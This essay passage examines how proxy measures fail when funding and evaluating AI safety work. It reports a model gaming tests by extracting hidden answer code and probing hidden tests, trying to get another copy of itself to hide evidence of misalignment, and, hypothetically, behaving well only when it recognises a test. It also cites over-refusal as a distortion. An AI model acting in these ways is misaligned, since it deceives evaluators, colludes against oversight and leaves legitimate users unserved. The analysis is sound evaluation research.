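In the *regressional* form, selecting for a high proxy score also selects for error that inflates the score. A proposal at the top of a grant panel's list is there partly because it happened to get generous reviewers. Manheim and Garrabrant say this is unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) nevertheless describes it as the easiest form to beat and advises readers to "just use Bayes", which here means shrinkage.

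The *extremal* form appears when selection goes beyond the range in which anyone has checked the proxy. Among chatbots that refuse between 60% and 90% of dangerous requests, those that refuse more may well be safer. A developer who pushes the refusal rate to 100% could produce a chatbot that also refuses vaccine researchers, who then switch to one with fewer safeguards. Shrinkage doesn't correct for this, because the error isn't random and doesn't appear in past data.

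A proxy can also correlate with the goal without causing it, which leads to the *causal* form. Careful developers may publish longer safety reports because they have run more tests. A regulator that rewards length will get longer reports, but not necessarily more tests. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example from AI training. Informative answers tend to be long, so a scoring model learns to favour length, and selecting answers by their scores then produces longer answers that are no better.

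Finally, in the *adversarial* form, someone with different aims exploits the proxy. If a developer pays testers for every jailbreak they find, a tester can reword one jailbreak 40 times and collect 40 payments. Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of response to an incentive a "cobra effect", after a story, possibly untrue, that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones.

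This can happen without anyone falsifying anything. Suppose a company tests a useless safeguard ten times and reports only the best result. That result will average 1.54 standard errors above zero, even if the company ran each test properly. Mudd and colleagues point out that in such cases the analyst has to model how the company chose what to report, as well as applying ordinary shrinkage. An outsider can't do that without knowing how many tests the company ran.

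### Uptake, citations and impact scores

FutureSearch's proxy for impact was documented use of a project's work by an outsider. Its general question ruled out passing citations, but at least five of the 18 specific outcomes are citations in official documents, hearings or similar sources. A group that knew donors were using this measure could spend its time persuading a friendly official to cite it. The citation would count the same whether it took little effort and changed nothing or was exactly the kind of influence the donor wants.

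Citations have a similar problem, because a researcher can probably attract more of them by choosing a popular topic than by working on a neglected risk. Both measures also miss work that people use without saying so publicly, such as a method that a developer adopts internally. A donor who relied on FutureSearch's list would never consider the proposals it left out.

Fixed impact scores can hide a problem in the same way. In the airline study, Maji and Ghose Chowdhury gave every look-up request an impact of 1 and never updated the scores from results. Suppose one look-up always reveals another passenger's passport number. Its impact times its failure rate is 1, so a tester would rank it below an irreversible action with an impact of 5 that fails 30% of the time, which scores 1.5. More runs wouldn't correct the ranking, because the error is in the impact score rather than the failure rate.

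### When a safety score measures general ability

Benchmark scores are an especially tempting proxy because they are quick to get and easy to compare. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested whether common safety benchmarks measure anything beyond how capable a model is. They combined 26 chat models' results on 12 ordinary benchmarks into a single capability score, weighting the benchmarks so that the score varied as much as possible between models. They then calculated the rank correlation between this score and the models' scores on each safety benchmark, scoring every safety benchmark so that higher meant safer.

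| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages; used in research on supervising very capable AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Conversation that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −0.50 |
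| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

The ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with each other, so the top four safety benchmarks correlate with capability at least as strongly as a typical capability benchmark does. QuALITY was also one of the benchmarks the 2022 forecasting tournament used to measure AI progress. Ren and colleagues use *safetywashing* to mean presenting capability gains as safety gains, whether or not anyone means to mislead.

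A funder that pays for higher scores on such a benchmark may be paying for gains that would have come with the next, larger model anyway. On this evidence, work on reducing sycophancy is a better candidate for funding, because sycophancy was worse in the more capable models.

A project aimed at a benchmark that correlates highly with general capability may still be useful, because the correlations compare different models, whereas a safety method changes one model. If a method raises a model's TruthfulQA score while its general capability stays the same, the gain comes from the method. A reviewer can check this with fairly little effort by asking for the model's TruthfulQA and general capability scores with and without the method.

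A low correlation does not guarantee quality either, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A benchmark that scored models by coin toss would have a correlation near zero. With only 26 models, the correlation for Discrim-Eval could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.6. The models are also old, including Llama 2 and the first Mixtral models. The correlation for sycophancy in particular may be different now, so a funder should recalculate these correlations before using them to rank proposals.

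The study is also relevant to how funders score forecasters. Across chat models answering exam questions, the Brier score had a 0.955 correlation with accuracy, while a direct measure of the gap between stated confidence and accuracy had a correlation with accuracy of only 0.20. Ren and colleagues explain this by decomposing the Brier score, which rewards a model for knowing the answers as well as for being calibrated. A funder who wants to know whether to believe a model's probabilities should therefore measure miscalibration separately.

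Forecasters who choose their own questions can improve their Brier scores by adding easy ones, without forecasting any better. If someone has a Brier score of 0.21 on ten hard questions, adding 30 near-certainties, each correctly forecast at 99%, would bring their average down to about 0.05. Asking everyone the same questions prevents this. If that isn't possible, the funder can measure how much each forecaster improves on the base rate, which gives almost no credit for questions that anyone could answer.

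### When the tested system distorts the ranking

In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* described adversarial effects as unlikely in its experiments, because the models it studied weren't capable enough to manipulate their scores deliberately. Current models are often capable enough to do this.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the length of task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completes half of the time (its 50% time horizon). METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to find out what was in the hidden tests.

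| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. If a tester sent every model with a horizon above 24 hours for a longer study, whether this model was sent would depend on the scoring method.

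None of the three methods is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, which might have solved some tasks honestly if cheating had been impossible. Counting it as success treats finding the answer as the same as doing the work. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR doesn't regard any of the figures as robust. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, though cheating could presumably have affected some of those scores too.

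The width of the range is more useful for setting priorities than any single estimate. The cheating is itself a finding, and a model whose result depends this much on how it is scored deserves a closer look.

A model that recognises tests causes the opposite problem, because it makes a dangerous scenario look safe. Suppose a scenario has an impact of 5, and an agent would fail it in 40% of real uses. If the agent recognises 90% of test runs and behaves well in those, it will fail only 4% of tests, and ten runs have a 66% chance of showing no failures. With a Beta(1, 1) prior, ten passes give a mean failure rate of 1/12, so the scenario scores 5 × 1/12 = 0.42 instead of the 2.0 it would score with the real failure rate. A scenario with an impact of 1 in which the agent failed five of ten runs scores 0.5, so it would rank higher.

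Adaptive testing makes this worse because a scenario the agent passes gets fewer runs, and so fewer chances to reveal a failure. Setting a minimum number of runs for every high-impact scenario helps a little. With 100 runs, the tester would expect to see about four failures. But the minimum uses up runs that would have found more failures elsewhere, and it doesn't help if the agent detects every test.

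### When fewer faults are bad news

Counting the incidents a developer detects can also mislead. If 100 incidents occur and monitoring catches 20% of them, the developer records 20. A later count of five could mean that only 25 incidents occurred, or that 100 still occurred but the model had got better at hiding them.

OpenAI noticed and reported obvious misbehaviour by GPT-5.6 Sol, including attempts to instruct another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR was partly reassured, because it thinks this suggests that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR says it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults.

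Catching clumsy cheating is only modest evidence that the same monitoring would catch skilful concealment, which weakens the argument. The evaluation also took place under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve the post, although METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

METR does note that OpenAI refrains from training the model on its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering. This should keep the evidence useful, because training against suspicious reasoning could teach a model to hide its intentions without changing them. It also means the developer gives up an easy way to make the reasoning look better. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes examining developers' internal incidents and whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse problems. This requires deep access to internal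 systems, which ordinary pre-release tests don't provide.

### What the other remedies cost

Shrinkage requires only a spreadsheet, but it corrects only random error. Other remedies may help with the remaining forms of Goodhart's law, but they cost more.

Using several proxies helps if their errors differ. In the example with 20 projects, averaging two independent estimates of each project would raise the true value of the top choice from 1.32 to 1.52. If the errors had a correlation of 0.8, it would rise only to 1.35. Adding a second benchmark that tracks general capability is therefore unlikely to help much. Second estimates also use up the budget, and a funder who can pay for only 20 estimates does better to review all 20 projects once than to review ten random projects twice (a true value of about 1.26). A good compromise is to review every project once and then get a fresh estimate of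 the leading few.

Several proxies are also harder to game than one, if a project has to do reasonably well on each. If the funder adds up the scores instead, applicants can concentrate on whichever is easiest to inflate.

A delayed audit checks some funded projects against the real goal a few years later. This could catch all four kinds of failure, but it deters gaming only if an audit is likely enough. Suppose that gaming the proxy wins an applicant a £200,000 grant, and that an audited applicant who gamed it must repay the money and face a further penalty. If the funder audits one grant in ten, the penalty has to exceed £1.8 million to make gaming unprofitable. If it audits half of them, the penalty has to exceed only £200,000, which is roughly the loss of the next grant. Small funders should probably audit a large share of their biggest grants, rather than a few grants of every size.

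Meta's repeated experiments are in effect audits, and they revealed exaggerated results, but their goal was easy to measure. An auditor of a safety grant would often have to rely on judgement, and the researchers who estimated the value of the 2018 grants disagreed widely even four years later.

Hiding the criteria makes gaming harder, but GPT-5.6 Sol obtained material that METR had hidden, so secrecy alone is weak protection against a capable agent. Questions about future events are safer because nobody has the answers yet. Hiding the criteria also makes honest work harder. Claude Opus 5.0 chose experiments about half as efficiently when it didn't know the scoring rule, though the drop could have been chance. Applicants who don't know what a funder wants will presumably waste effort too. A funder could publish its goals and keep only the exact tests secret, changing them each round.

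The last option is to reserve some money for work that scores badly. Unlike a lottery, a reserve lets the funder judge which low-scoring projects to support. How much value this loses depends on why the projects scored badly. If the funder in the example supports the top five of its 20 projects, their total true value averages about 4.3. Replacing the fifth with a random project from the bottom half lowers that total by about 25%. Replacing it with an average project that the proxy can't score at all, such as a shared workspace under FutureSearch's question, lowers it by only about 12%. A reserve is therefore better suited to work that the measure doesn't fit than to work that it fits and rates poorly.

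There is little evidence that people can pick the right exceptions. In the closest test, the simulated "golden ticket" for rejected conference papers did about as well as choosing at random. Anyone who tries a reserve should also decide beforehand how to judge the results without the usual proxy, since work that the proxy can't measure will look like a failure even if it is useful.
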